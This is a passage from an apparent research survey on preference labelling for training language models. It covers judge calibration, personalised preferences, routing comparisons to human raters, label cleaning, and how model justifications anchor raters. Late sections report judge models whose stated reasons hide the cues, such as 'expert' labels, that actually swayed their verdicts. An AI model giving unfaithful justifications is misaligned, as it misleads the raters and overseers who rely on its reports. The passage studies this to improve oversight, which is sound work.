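|---|---|---|
| Stated by the judge | 0.121 | 0.194 |
| Share of ten samples | 0.223 | 0.065 |
| Probe on activations | 0.047 | 0.077 |

Repeated sampling was the best of the three methods for one judge and the worst for the other, so a method that works on one model may not work on another. The probe was good for both and needed about a tenth of the computation of sampling. It did worse on RewardBench, an easier benchmark, where the expected calibration error (ECE) for an eight-billion-parameter Llama judge was 0.145 with the probe and 0.038 with stated confidence. Judges tend to be overconfident, but they are usually right on RewardBench, so their high stated confidence was close to their accuracy, while the probe's confidence was too low.

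Moderate confidence can be correct in predicting preferences. If raters split 60/40 between two responses, even a perfect judge should give the more popular one a probability of 60%. But as with a reward model, a single probability does not show whether the uncertainty comes from rater noise or could be reduced.

### What an average preference leaves out

A predictor that is well calibrated for a population can be badly calibrated for every person in it. Suppose 60% of people always prefer formal answers and 40% always prefer casual ones. A predictor trained on everyone's choices gives a 60% chance that a person will prefer the formal answer. This is right for the group, but the correct figure for any one person is 100% or 0%. If the developer uses the more likely choice as the label, every label favours formal answers and the data no longer reflect the preference of the other 40%.

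A predictor can be more accurate if it takes into account who is choosing. Barreto and colleagues show that its accuracy can then match the probability of each person's more likely choice, instead of the group's. In this example, the maximum accuracy rises from 60% to 100%. When everyone has the same taste, the maximum stays the same, and the more flexible predictor may need more data.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a position paper, points out that the losses add up for someone in the minority on formality, level of detail and style. If people split 60/40 on each, independently, 6% are in the minority on all three. Only 22% are in the majority on all three, so most people are in the minority on at least one.

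Models also predict some groups' ratings less accurately than others'. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, asked models to rate how polite or offensive texts were, and compared the average ratings with those of people in three age groups. For politeness, GPT-5.2 with a few worked examples missed the average rating of people aged 50 and over by 16 percentage points, about twice its average error across the groups. For offensiveness, its error for people aged 50 and over was more than 24 points with every style of prompt, and was largest, at 28 points, when it was told to answer as a person with a given background. These were ratings of single texts, and the samples of older raters were small, so errors on comparisons could differ.

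Training may be part of the cause. Galatolo and Beloucif studied model activations on PRISM, a dataset of choices by people from many countries. In a pretrained Llama model, chosen and rejected responses had clearly different average activations. In the version tuned to be a helpful assistant, the difference shrank or vanished. On standard preference datasets, the same kind of tuning usually made the difference larger. This suggests that tuning to mainstream preferences can erase information about other people's preferences, though the clearest example comes from a model with only one billion parameters.

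It is hard to measure how far individuals' preferences depart from the average. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) took 115 Chatbot Arena users with at least 25 votes each, ranked 20 chatbots by each user's votes, and compared each ranking with the one from everyone's votes. The average correlation, where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.43 with Elo ratings and 0.04 with the Bradley–Terry model. They conclude that the overall ranking fails most users. But the users averaged 59 queries each, so each chatbot took part in only about six of a typical user's comparisons, few enough that chance alone would make the rankings differ widely. The large gap between the two methods' results on the same votes also suggests that much of the difference between individual and overall rankings is noise.

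Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, avoided the noise by constructing the pairs. For 2,830 questions, a model wrote one response that met the asker's known criteria and another that deliberately ignored them. Gemini 3 Flash, the best predictor tested, picked the response that met the criteria no more than 75.9% of the time in any subject area. It had no information about the asker, so it probably did this well only because personal criteria overlap with general ones. Ignoring the criteria also made the second response somewhat worse in general, lowering its helpfulness from about 4.9 to 4.4 out of 5.

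Adding up to ten of the asker's past queries and descriptions to the prompt made predictions less accurate. Reward models are trained on prompts and responses, and get little training in inferring what someone's history implies about a new question. When a separate model converted the history into a list of likely criteria, accuracy returned to its original level and often exceeded it.

The results are weaker on real ratings of personalised answers. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that trained reward models' ratings had a correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings, about the same as those of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Even trained annotators, who were rating answers meant for someone else, agreed only moderately.

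Developers who want to predict individuals' preferences can start by recording which rater gave each label, which standard training data usually omits. Barreto and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the gap between a predictor's error on new people and its error on the training data. With a fixed number of raters, this limit does not shrink to zero however many comparisons each rater answers. For a given budget, it is lowest when every comparison goes to a different rater. But one answer is too little to learn a person's tastes, so developers who want to adapt to individuals still have to collect several answers from each person.

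## Deciding which comparisons still go to people

A preference predictor can label every comparison, but some of its labels will be wrong. Developers usually keep a label if the predictor's confidence is above a set threshold and send the comparison to a rater if it is not. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) calls this the dominant way to combine models and people in labelling work.

### When a threshold pays

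Suppose the router sends a share s of the items to people. Compared with accepting every predicted label, accuracy changes by

s × (people's accuracy on those items − the predictor's accuracy on those items).

Routing can therefore help even when the predictor is better than people overall. For this to work, the predictor's confidence has to be roughly calibrated, so that most of its mistakes are on low-confidence items, and people's mistakes have to fall partly on other items. If people do as badly as the predictor on the items they receive, routing gains nothing.

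Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on fact-checking. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini responses was accurate, and the answer key was the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers. The AI rater, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, made 50 attempts at each sentence, searching the web and giving a verdict each time. The researchers discarded badly formatted attempts and took the most common verdict as the AI label. The AI rater's confidence was the share of the remaining attempts that agreed with that label, which ranged from 0.5 to 1. Separately, 475 people recruited online rated the same sentences without help. Each sentence got about 5.5 ratings, and the majority became the human label.

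The researchers set the cutoff at 0.62. The first row of the table follows from the other two.

| Sentences | Number | AI correct | People correct (majority vote) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence above 0.62 | 1,638 | 92% | 82% |
| Confidence 0.62 or below | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

On the 280 doubtful sentences, the AI was right 169 times and people were right about 200 times. Sending those sentences to people adds about 30 correct labels across all 1,918 sentences, which raises overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. Both were less accurate on the doubtful sentences than on the rest, but people's accuracy fell by 11 points and the AI's by 32. Showing people the evidence the AI had found raised overall accuracy further, to 91.3%.

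Jain and colleagues chose the cutoff on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which slightly inflates it. But a range of cutoffs below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so the gain does not depend on one exact value. The AI rater is now old, and the human raters would probably outperform a current model on fewer sentences.

### Setting the cutoff

A confidence of 0.9 does not guarantee 90% accuracy. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) set a modest standard in advance. On the median task, labels with a confidence of at least 0.9 had to be 85% accurate and cover 15% of the items. The confident labels were not accurate enough to keep without checks, but confidence still helped to rank items on most tasks. A developer with similar results can use the ranking and choose the cutoff by measuring accuracy on a labelled sample.

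Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HyPAC*, do this with two cutoffs. A fast model labels the items with the least uncertainty, a slower reasoning model labels the next group, and people label the rest. The method tries many pairs of cutoffs on a calibration sample with known answers. For each pair, it computes a cautious estimate of the error rate,

observed error + 1.645 × s/√m,

where m is the number of items in the sample and s is the standard deviation of the errors. The factor 1.645 gives 95% confidence. Suppose a pair of cutoffs produces 12 wrong labels in 400, or 3%. Then s is 0.17, the estimate is 0.03 + 1.645 × 0.17/20 = 4.4%, and the cutoffs pass a 5% limit. With 3 wrong labels in 100, the observed error is the same but the estimate is 5.8%, so they fail. HyPAC picks the cheapest pair that passes.

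With a 5% limit on error, Zeng and colleagues' routing method saved between 46% and 86% of the labelling cost on five benchmarks of knowledge, maths, logic and programming, and its average error stayed below 4.5%. A simpler routing rule without its safety margin exceeded the limit. The study used the benchmarks' answer keys in place of human raters and set the cost of each human label equal to that of 32,768 tokens of model output.

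Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, had already applied the idea to preferences, sending doubtful pairs to a stronger model. On a subset of Chatbot Arena where GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement with people, their method exceeded 80% agreement while covering almost 80% of the pairs. *SCOPE* (2026) similarly limits the error rate among accepted verdicts, and points out that a judge that favours the first or second position can be both confident and wrong.

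These guarantees hold only while new comparisons resemble the calibration sample. In RLHF, the model that writes the responses changes during training, so the developer has to keep collecting new samples. The cutoffs may also fail when raters choose among several responses instead of two. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) found that, as the number of candidates grows, higher confidence no longer reliably means less disagreement with people. *Double Triangle Annotation* sends people the items on which independent models disagree, without using confidence scores.

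### Preferences have no answer key

The DeepMind task was factual, so applying its result to preferences is an inference. Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences. That is true of people as a group, but one rater can misjudge what others want.

Sending low-confidence comparisons to a rater can make the labels worse. Suppose people split 60/40 between two responses, and a well-calibrated predictor gives the more popular one a 60% probability. A confidence threshold would send this pair to a rater because 60% is low. But the predictor's choice would match a randomly chosen person's choice 60% of the time, while a rater's label would match it only 52% of the time.

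Now suppose 95% of people prefer the casual version of an email, but the predictor has no data on tone and gives it a 50% chance of being preferred. A guess matches a person's choice half the time, while a rater's label matches another person's choice 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time. The threshold treats the two pairs almost alike. A router for preferences should therefore select pairs whose uncertainty more labels could reduce, not just those with low confidence.

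It can still be useful to send people some pairs on which preferences are closely divided, because their answers over many pairs preserve a split such as 60/40. Accepted predictions lose that split if the developer stores only the predicted winner and not the probability.

Disagreement among people also makes error limits harder to meet. If people split 90/10 on every pair, even a perfect predictor disagrees with 10% of human labels. HyPAC's 5% limit covers all items and counts human labels as correct, so the predictor could label at most half the pairs. If the 5% limit applied only to the verdicts accepted from the predictor, the predictor could label none.

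### Which pairs favour people

A router can also use features of the pair, such as whether the question has a checkable answer. *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a project that built reward models from both human and model labels, gives evidence on this feature. The researchers divided human-verified pairs into objective and subjective ones, then relabelled them using four methods. The table shows how often each method matched the verified label.

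| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People alone, without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| Models with human curation and similar human-labelled pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

People led models by 6 points on objective pairs and by 13 on subjective ones, which made up about a quarter of the data. A router that used only this distinction would send the subjective pairs to people first. The best method used both human and model labels. For each new pair, it found up to eight similar pairs that people had labelled and put them in the models' prompt, so one human label could guide many model labels.

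The answer key is biased toward the combined methods because the people who made it could use search engines and leading language models, while the people in the second row could not. For subjective pairs, the key also depends on the judgment of one small team following written guidelines, and another team might have chosen differently.

The project also used human labels to find out where its reward model was weak. For every human-labelled pair that the reward model got wrong, the system fetched eight similar unlabelled pairs and had language models label them. When the reward model chose correctly, with probability p on its choice, the system fetched 8 × (1 − p) pairs, rounded up, which is one pair at 90% and four at 60%. A confident mistake therefore led to as many new labels as a hesitant one, which would not happen if pairs were selected by a confidence threshold.

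After eight rounds, reward models from the full method averaged 83.0 on a set of benchmarks. A version without human guidance reached 74.5.

### Ranking labels by agreement with a reward model

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, use a reward model to search for mistakes in labels that a language model has already given. The method has seven steps:

1. **Label everything.** GPT-4o picks a winner in every pair.
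2. **Train a reward model** on those labels.
3. **Rank the pairs** by the score of the labelled winner minus the score of the labelled loser. A large positive gap means that the reward model agrees with the label. A negative gap means that it favours the other response, even though it trained on that label.
4. **Trust the top**, where the gap is large and positive.
5. **Flip the bottom.** The cutoff mirrors the one for the top, so if the trusted region starts at a gap of +2, the method reverses labels with gaps below −2.
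6. **Ask people** about the pairs next to the flipped ones, starting at −2 and moving up.
7. **Retrain** on the trusted and human-labelled pairs, with each human label counted four times, and return to step 3.

The method relies on GPT-4o labeling most easy pairs correctly. The reward model then learns the general pattern, and a label that strongly contradicts that pattern is probably wrong.

People do not label the middle of the ranking, just below the trusted region. Xu and colleagues expect slightly more than half the labels there to be right, and consider human labels inefficient for that reason. This is debatable, because people could correct more errors there than in a group where most labels are wrong. If only 30% of a group's labels are right, flipping them all makes 70% right without any human labels, and people would then correct 30 in every 100. In a group where 52% are right,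 people would correct 48. However, nobody knows how accurate a group is without collecting some human labels from it.

In each round, people label 4% of a random quarter of the dataset, or 1% of the whole. On HH-RLHF, about 6% of the human labels (roughly 9,700) raised test accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. On TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, 7% (roughly 6,500) raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. The researchers then used the final reward model to label each full dataset and trained a small language model on the result by DPO. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as judge, preferred the model's responses after DPO to its responses before.

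| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

In a separate test on HH-RLHF, accuracy stayed near 76% after five rounds without human labels. Adding human labels did not change this when the researchers gave them no extra weight and kept doubtful pairs in training. The full method reached 87.7%.

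However, no raters took part. Xu and colleagues took the "human" labels from the two public datasets, trained a reward model on all of them, and then flipped every label that the model contradicted, which was 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR. They used the resulting labels as the truth in all the experiments. This explains how accuracy on HH-RLHF could reach 89.6%, even though the rate of agreement between raters limits accuracy on the original labels to 75% or less. The flipping left only preferences that a reward model could learn, which suits a method built on reward models.

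The 6–7% also counts only the labels that the method used. People had to provide all the labels because the preparation needed them. Xu and colleagues say they flipped labels because human errors are mixed in with the hard pairs that RLTHF sends to people. Real raters would make those errors too, and each error would count four times in training.

### When a model's vote should overrule a human label

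When a model and a person disagree on a question with two possible answers, exactly one of them is right, and more often it is the one who is more accurate on that kind of question. In the DeepMind study, the AI was 92% accurate above the cutoff and people were 82% accurate. If their errors were independent, the AI was right in about 72% of their disagreements there. Below the cutoff, the human label was more likely to be right.

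For preferences, researchers usually judge the overruling of labels by its effect on training. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways to clean preference data on four datasets. After each cleaning, they trained a model with DPO and scored its responses with a separate reward model. One method acted on any label that more than half of six public reward models contradicted. Another used GPT-4o as a single judge. The table shows average scores, comparable only within a column. PKU-SafeRLHF is about safety and HelpSteer2 about helpfulness.

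| Treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Majority vote, remove the pair | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority vote, flip the label | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Single judge, remove the pair | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |

Removing the pairs marked by majority vote gave better results than no cleaning on all four datasets, while flipping their labels helped only on HH-RLHF. Yeh and Li examined 50 of the marked pairs in HelpSteer2 and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions that gave no product data. Flipping the label does not help with such pairs, or with pairs in which both responses are harmful.

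Flipping labels also helped Xu and colleagues on HH-RLHF, where training on the flipped labels gave a win rate of 55.7%, compared with 51.0% for the original labels. However, Yeh and Li found that a similar method lowered the average score from 6.00 to 5.25 on the same dataset. They flipped the labels that a group of reward models trained on that dataset contradicted most. The evidence for flipping human labels is therefore mixed even on one dataset, though the studies used different language models and measures of success. Both studies also used models to judge the outcome, and these may favor the same kinds of responses as the models used to clean the labels.

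*Skywork-Reward-V2* suggests that the reliability of flipping preference labels depends on which models vote. People agreed with only 57% to 61% of the flips chosen by earlier public reward models, but with 92% of those chosen by two reward models from the project's own human-guided process. A label that is right 92% of the time carries 0.60 bits about the correct choice, compared with 0.014 bits for one that is right 57% of the time. But most of the labels in that test came from models, because the project had set aside the human-labelled pairs for its first stage. The 92% figure is therefore weak evidence about how well models would do at overruling people.

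Cleaning by majority vote can also erase real preferences. If 60% of raters prefer formal answers, models that predict the formal answer will contradict every label from the other 40%, so removing or flipping those labels leaves data in which everyone likes formal answers. A model with a proven record can reasonably overrule one hurried rater on a factual or coding question, but on a question of taste it would be safer to ask more people, or to keep the label and record who gave it.

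### Money, time and harder work

Suppose a developer has 100,000 comparisons, a human label costs $1 and a model label costs one cent. Having people label everything would cost $100,000, while having the model label everything and people relabel 15% would cost $16,000. But the DeepMind result used 5.5 ratings per sentence, and at that rate the human labels for the 15% would cost $82,500.

Collecting one rating per sentence instead of a majority vote may be a better use of raters' time. In a later wave of the study, single raters without help were 67.3% accurate on the same 280 sentences, compared with 60.5% for the AI. One rating per sentence would therefore add about 19 correct labels, compared with 30 from majority votes. At the first wave's pace of 25 ratings an hour, the majority votes took about 61 hours, or two hours for each extra correct label. Single ratings would take 11 hours,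 or about 35 minutes for each extra correct label.

Routing easy comparisons to a model cuts rater time by less than it cuts the number of comparisons, because the hard ones left for people take longer. Suppose an easy comparison takes one minute and a hard one takes seven, as it did for the annotators who compared long answers to difficult questions. If 15 in every 100 are hard, labelling all 100 takes 190 minutes and labelling only the hard ones takes 105. People see 85% fewer comparisons, but their time falls by only about 45%. Pay per comparison would have to rise to match the longer average time, and a rater who sees only hard pairs may tire sooner.

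Higher pay may not make raters more accurate. Jain and colleagues offered a bonus equal to the hourly rate to raters who were at least 80% accurate. Accuracy on the 280 sentences rose from 67.3% to 68.9%, a difference that could be chance. Practice seems to have helped more. Individual accuracy on all the sentences was 75.1% in the first wave and 82.7% in a later one with the same pool of raters. The number of items worth sending to people rises as raters improve and falls as models improve, so the developer needs fresh labels to reset the cutoff.

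Routing also leaves errors that no rater sees. After the 280 sentences went to people, about 205 of the 1,918 labels were still wrong, and the AI had given roughly 125 of those with confidence above the cutoff.

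## Model-written justifications and the consistency of human judgments

Routing leaves people with the hard comparisons, where they disagree most. Written justifications can make their choices more careful. Raters can write their own or read a model's before choosing. Developers can also train models on the justifications, whether people or models wrote them. Writing a justification seems to help raters, at least on tasks with a right answer. Reading a model's justification tends to move raters towards the model's choice, which helps only when the model is right.

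### Reasons that raters write themselves

The most detailed evidence comes from research on search engines. In *The Many Benefits of Annotator Rationales for Relevance Judgments*, McDonnell, Kutlu and colleagues (2017) paid online workers to judge whether web pages were relevant to a search. They collected about 10,000 judgments on 700 pages that had an existing answer key, using three designs. In the standard design, a worker only rated the page. In the rationale design, the worker also pasted in two or three sentences from the page that supported the rating. In the two-stage design, one worker did the rationale task, and four reviewers then confirmed or changed the rating.

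| Who judged each page | Accuracy (relevant or not) |
|---|---|
| One worker, no excerpt | 65% |
| One worker, with excerpt | 80% |
| One worker with excerpt, then one reviewer | 85% |
| Five workers, no excerpts | 86% |
| Five workers, with excerpts | 92% |
| Five workers, keeping only ratings with overlapping excerpts | 96% |
| One worker with excerpt, then four reviewers | 96% |

Requiring an excerpt raised a single worker's accuracy by 15 points. The scoring did not use the excerpts' content, so the requirement itself must have made the difference. McDonnell and colleagues suggest that workers thought harder, and that inventing an excerpt for a random answer takes about as much effort as doing the job honestly. Every design also paid five cents per task, so some careless workers may have avoided the longer task with an excerpt.

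The excerpts helped reviewers too. One worker rated a page as definitely not relevant to a search for dogs to adopt but pasted in a passage advertising dogs for adoption, so the reviewer recognised the rating as a slip. A single reviewer corrected about a quarter of the first worker's mistakes, and four corrected about 80%. No reviewer turned a correct judgment into a wrong one.

In *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, a longer account of the research, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues report that having to give an excerpt added almost no time for experienced workers, all of whom had completed at least 20 tasks, but did slow new workers.

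These results may carry over only partly to preferences, because a rater can quote the sentence that contains a mistake but can't quote a single sentence that shows a reply is too cold. Keeping only the ratings with overlapping excerpts would also be risky, because it would discard ratings from people who like a response for an unusual reason. Still, raters who write their own reasons don't all read the same advice first, so their mistakes have no common source.

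### Agreement can rise while accuracy falls

Preferences have no answer key, so developers often judge the quality of labels by how often raters agree. Agreement is a poor guide to quality when the raters have all seen the same advice.

Suppose two raters each pick the right answer 75% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

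0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%.

Now show both raters an AI's answer that is right 60% of the time. Each rater copies it in 80% of cases and otherwise decides alone, as before. Each rater's accuracy is then

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 63%.

Both raters copy the AI in 64% of cases, and then they always agree. In 32% of cases only one of them copies it, and they agree 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 55% of the time. In the remaining 4% neither copies it, and they agree 62.5% of the time, as before. Their overall agreement is

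0.64 + 0.32 × 0.55 + 0.04 × 0.625 = 84%.

Agreement has risen by more than 21 points and accuracy has fallen by 12.

Majority voting doesn't correct the errors of raters who copy the AI, because they mostly make the same mistakes. A majority of three such raters is right only 62% of the time, slightly less often than one of them alone. A majority of three independent raters would be right 84% of the time.

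The agreement rate also differs little between good and bad advice. If the AI were right 90% of the time, the raters would agree 89% of the time and be 87% accurate. A developer who saw only the agreement rates, 84% and 89%, would have little reason to suspect that accuracy differed by 24 points.

On questions of taste, copying a model's recommendation distorts the measured preference. Suppose people split 60/40 in favour of a formal reply, and a model recommends the formal reply. If raters copy the model in 80% of cases and otherwise use their own judgment, the share choosing the formal reply rises to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 92%, and agreement between raters rises from 52% to 85%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60/40 split implies a score gap of 0.41, and a 92/8 split implies a gap of 2.44. The reward model would therefore learn a strong preference where people are divided.

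In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), 300 people saw an AI judge's verdicts and reasoning and said whether they agreed. In every scenario, a majority agreed with the AI judge, but the paper warns that seeing the reasoning probably influenced them. This effect is called anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured anchoring by comparing annotators who saw labels suggested by a language model with a group that saw none. The 410 annotators marked which themes appeared in quotes from community conversations, a task with several plausible answers. Those who saw suggestions adopted many of them, which significantly changed the mix of labels. When the researchers used these labels as the answer key, the model's measured performance rose significantly, because the labels partly reflected its own suggestions.

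Annotators who saw suggestions felt more confident but were no faster. On the main dataset they took 66 to 91 seconds per label, compared with 54 without suggestions, although an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were may explain some of the difference. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI made no notable difference to how helpful they found them.

### What happens when raters read a model's reasons

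Giving raters reasons along with a suggested label might help them notice a mistake, because the label alone gives them nothing to check. The DeepMind fact-checking study tested which parts of a model's output help raters in this way. The output included a verdict, a confidence score, search results, quotations selected as evidence and reasoning about each claim. Jain and colleagues ran ten experiments at once, one without help and nine with different forms of help, each with about 72 people. They analysed the results on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was low. The table compares the raters who had help with those who had none.

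| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected evidence | More accurate | No clear change |
| Evidence and reasoning, no verdict | More accurate | Lower, but could be chance |
| Verdict alone | More accurate | Lower, but could be chance |
| Verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
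| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Two full arguments, one for each verdict | No clear change | No clear change |

Evidence was the only form of help that clearly improved raters' overall accuracy, to 73.3%. It raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right and did no harm when the AI was wrong (64.0% with evidence, 61.5% without). Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to between 84% and 86% when the AI was right, more than any other form of help. But it also lowered accuracy the most when the AI was wrong, so the overall gain disappeared.

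The evidence was useful partly because raters could check it. The assistant quoted web pages word for word, and the researchers told raters that the quotations were genuine but might be irrelevant or untrustworthy.

The combined system reached 91.3% accuracy in a later experiment, in which 264 people rated sentences with the evidence in view. Earlier participants could take part again, so practice may explain part of the gain over the 89.3% reached with unassisted raters.

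In a further wave, the combined system reached 90.3% with practised raters who worked without help. Showing them evidence no longer clearly helped, and showing them the full output, with verdicts and confidence, made them less accurate than no help. A developer who tests an assistant on new raters may therefore keep using it after it has started to make practised raters less accurate.

Raters also disagree less often when disagreeing takes more work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each screen gave a figure "according to the AI", though the researchers had written the figures themselves and put errors in some. Half the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They missed more errors than the other half but rejected fewer correct figures,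 and their overall accuracy was no lower.

People with a more favourable view of AI and automation missed more errors and were less accurate. A bonus for the top 10% made no difference, and neither did showing three wrong figures at the start. Participants caught 82% of spelling or digit errors, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts. Every participant saw suggestions, so the study can't show whether people would have done better without them.

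Decision-making research provides weak evidence in the same direction. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who read a language model's explanations overcame 16.2% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 37.5% for people who saw predicted probabilities, a difference just short of statistically significant. All four kinds of AI support more than doubled accuracy, from 24.6% to between 53.5% and 60.5%, but the study found no evidence that explanations helped more than the prediction alone.

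### The direct evidence on preferences

Checking facts and reading tables have right answers. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) includes the closest test on preferences as part of a larger study. In July and August 2026, the researchers collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether an AI's message was deceptive and whether a household robot should refuse a task. Some raters had no help. Others saw up to three candidate answers, each with a short reason written by Claude Sonnet. A third group worked through smaller questions that Gemini 3 Flash had written and mostly answered in advance.

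Across all the questions, a majority of three raters was right 62.5% of the time without help, 61.7% with the candidate answers and 64.5% with the smaller questions. These averages are similar, but raters' accuracy with the candidate answers depended heavily on whether the model itself got the question right. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong when answering alone, raters' accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with Sonnet's candidate answers. On those that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's. On the questions that the models got right, raters' accuracy rose with the candidate answers, by 7.3 points for Sonnet and 11.5 for Gemini.

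In the preference test, raters chose between two replies in a conversation, and the correct answer was the one that the original participant had preferred. The results for 412 pairs were:

| Who chose | Matched the original participant |
|---|---|
| Three raters, no help | 46.1% |
| Three raters with a reason for each candidate answer | 50.2% |
| Three raters with smaller questions answered in advance | 44.7% |
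| Claude Sonnet alone | 53.4% |
| Gemini alone | 48.8% |

Guessing would score 50%, and with 412 pairs the margin of error on each figure is about five points. None of the results is clearly better than chance, so the test provides almost no evidence on whether justifications improve preference labels. The researchers also have no record of assigning raters to the groups at random.

The scores were low partly because raters did not see the earlier part of the conversation. In one example, a user asked about the harmful effects of music, and one reply ended with a question about whether these resembled what the user had seen in a film. The original participant and the three raters without help preferred that reply. Sonnet rejected it on the grounds that the question about a film seemed out of place. Gemini's smaller questions were whether the user had mentioned a film and whether the reply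 contained an irrelevant reference, and the answers it had filled in counted against the reply. All six raters who had help chose the other reply.

The example shows that a few lines of reasoning can move every rater in the same direction, but it doesn't show whether the reasoning was wrong. The film might have made perfect sense in the context of the whole conversation.

So there is no good evidence yet that model-written justifications make preference labels better. A fair test would randomly assign raters to read the justifications or not, show all of them everything the original participant saw, and compare their choices with those of a large independent group. Higher agreement among the raters who read the justifications would not be enough to show that their labels were better.

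### What a reason tells the rater

A justification can help a rater by pointing to something in the responses that the rater can check, or by explaining why the model chose as it did, which might help the rater decide how far to trust the model.

Justifications are more promising when they point to something a rater can check. *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two answers calculate the height of a box with volume 96 and base area 16. In its justification, a model writes that the second answer contains a calculation error. A rater can divide 96 by 16, get 6, and see that the second answer gives 5. The justification is useful even if the model picked the first answer for some other reason. By contrast, a rater can't easily check a claim that one reply is more engaging, and may accept it anyway.

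People don't reliably distinguish plausible reasoning from faithful reasoning. In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) scored models' step-by-step answers to maths and logic questions on 12 attributes, then measured which attributes best predicted people's preferences. The best predictors were correctness, completeness and plausibility. They define plausibility as sounding right or seeming believable, "regardless of truth". Faithfulness, meaning that the reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer or the evidence it was given, ranked among the five most influential attributes in only one of their eight analyses. If raters respond to justifications in the same way, a false one that sounds right will often persuade them.

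The second way requires the stated reasons to be the real ones. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it reflects the features of the text that determined the verdict. It suggests testing this by keeping both responses the same, changing something that should not matter, such as a label, and seeing whether the verdict or the explanation changes.

*The Silent Judge* (2025) told a judge model that a response came from an expert, a person or another model, or that it was old or recent. These cues swayed the model's verdicts, but it usually justified them by the quality of the content and didn't mention the cue. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) swapped such cues between the two responses being compared and again found that models rarely mentioned them in their justifications, even when the verdicts changed sharply.

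A rater who reads in the justification that a response is clearer and more thorough therefore can't tell that the model favoured it because of an "expert" label, and so can't discount that bias.

### Ways to limit anchoring

The simplest precaution is to have raters choose before they see any justification. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which asking for an initial decision reduced over-reliance on AI advice, and Shi and colleagues propose testing this approach for overseeing AI systems. Each rater would give one label before reading the justification and one after. Changes between the two would show how much the justifications influence raters, and on questions of taste the developer could train on the first label. Each comparison would take longer, however, and neither study tested this design on preferences.

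Another precaution is to give reasons for both sides. In the DeepMind study, showing raters a full argument for each verdict avoided over-reliance, but they did no better than without help. The arguments contained twice as much text as the next longest form of help, so some raters may have ignored them. The model was also not trained to argue for both sides.

Shi and colleagues tested a shorter version of the same idea, showing raters candidate answers in random order and hiding the model's confidence. Raters still usually picked the model's first choice. In the preference test, when that choice was wrong and another candidate was right, raters who picked a candidate chose the right one only 16% of the time. The wording may have revealed which answer the model preferred. In one deception question, Sonnet justified the wrong answer by stating flatly that the AI had been truthful, but began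 its reason for the right answer with "one could argue". All three raters without help got the question right, and two of the three with help got it wrong.

A fairer version would tell the model that one response is better and ask it to argue for that response, then do the same for the other. Ye and colleagues use such hints to produce training data, and the hints reliably get a model to argue for either side. Hints would probably make the arguments more equal in tone, but they can't make them equally good when one response is worse.

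Showing raters only evidence worked best in fact-checking, and a model can do the same for some comparisons. For example, it can report that a prompt asked for under 100 words and one response has 140, or run both versions of a piece of code and show the results. This evidence still steers the rater if the model selects it to favour one response, so the model should report the same checks for both. Splitting the judgment into smaller questions is riskier. Shi and colleagues found that in one factual dataset the model had already answered 96% of the smaller questions, so raters mostly reviewed its conclusions.

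Raters could also respond to contradictions between justifications. In a small study, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who noticed a chatbot contradicting itself often asked follow-up questions to resolve the conflict. A developer could sample a few justifications and show raters any conflicts between them, though no one seems to have tried this with preference comparisons.

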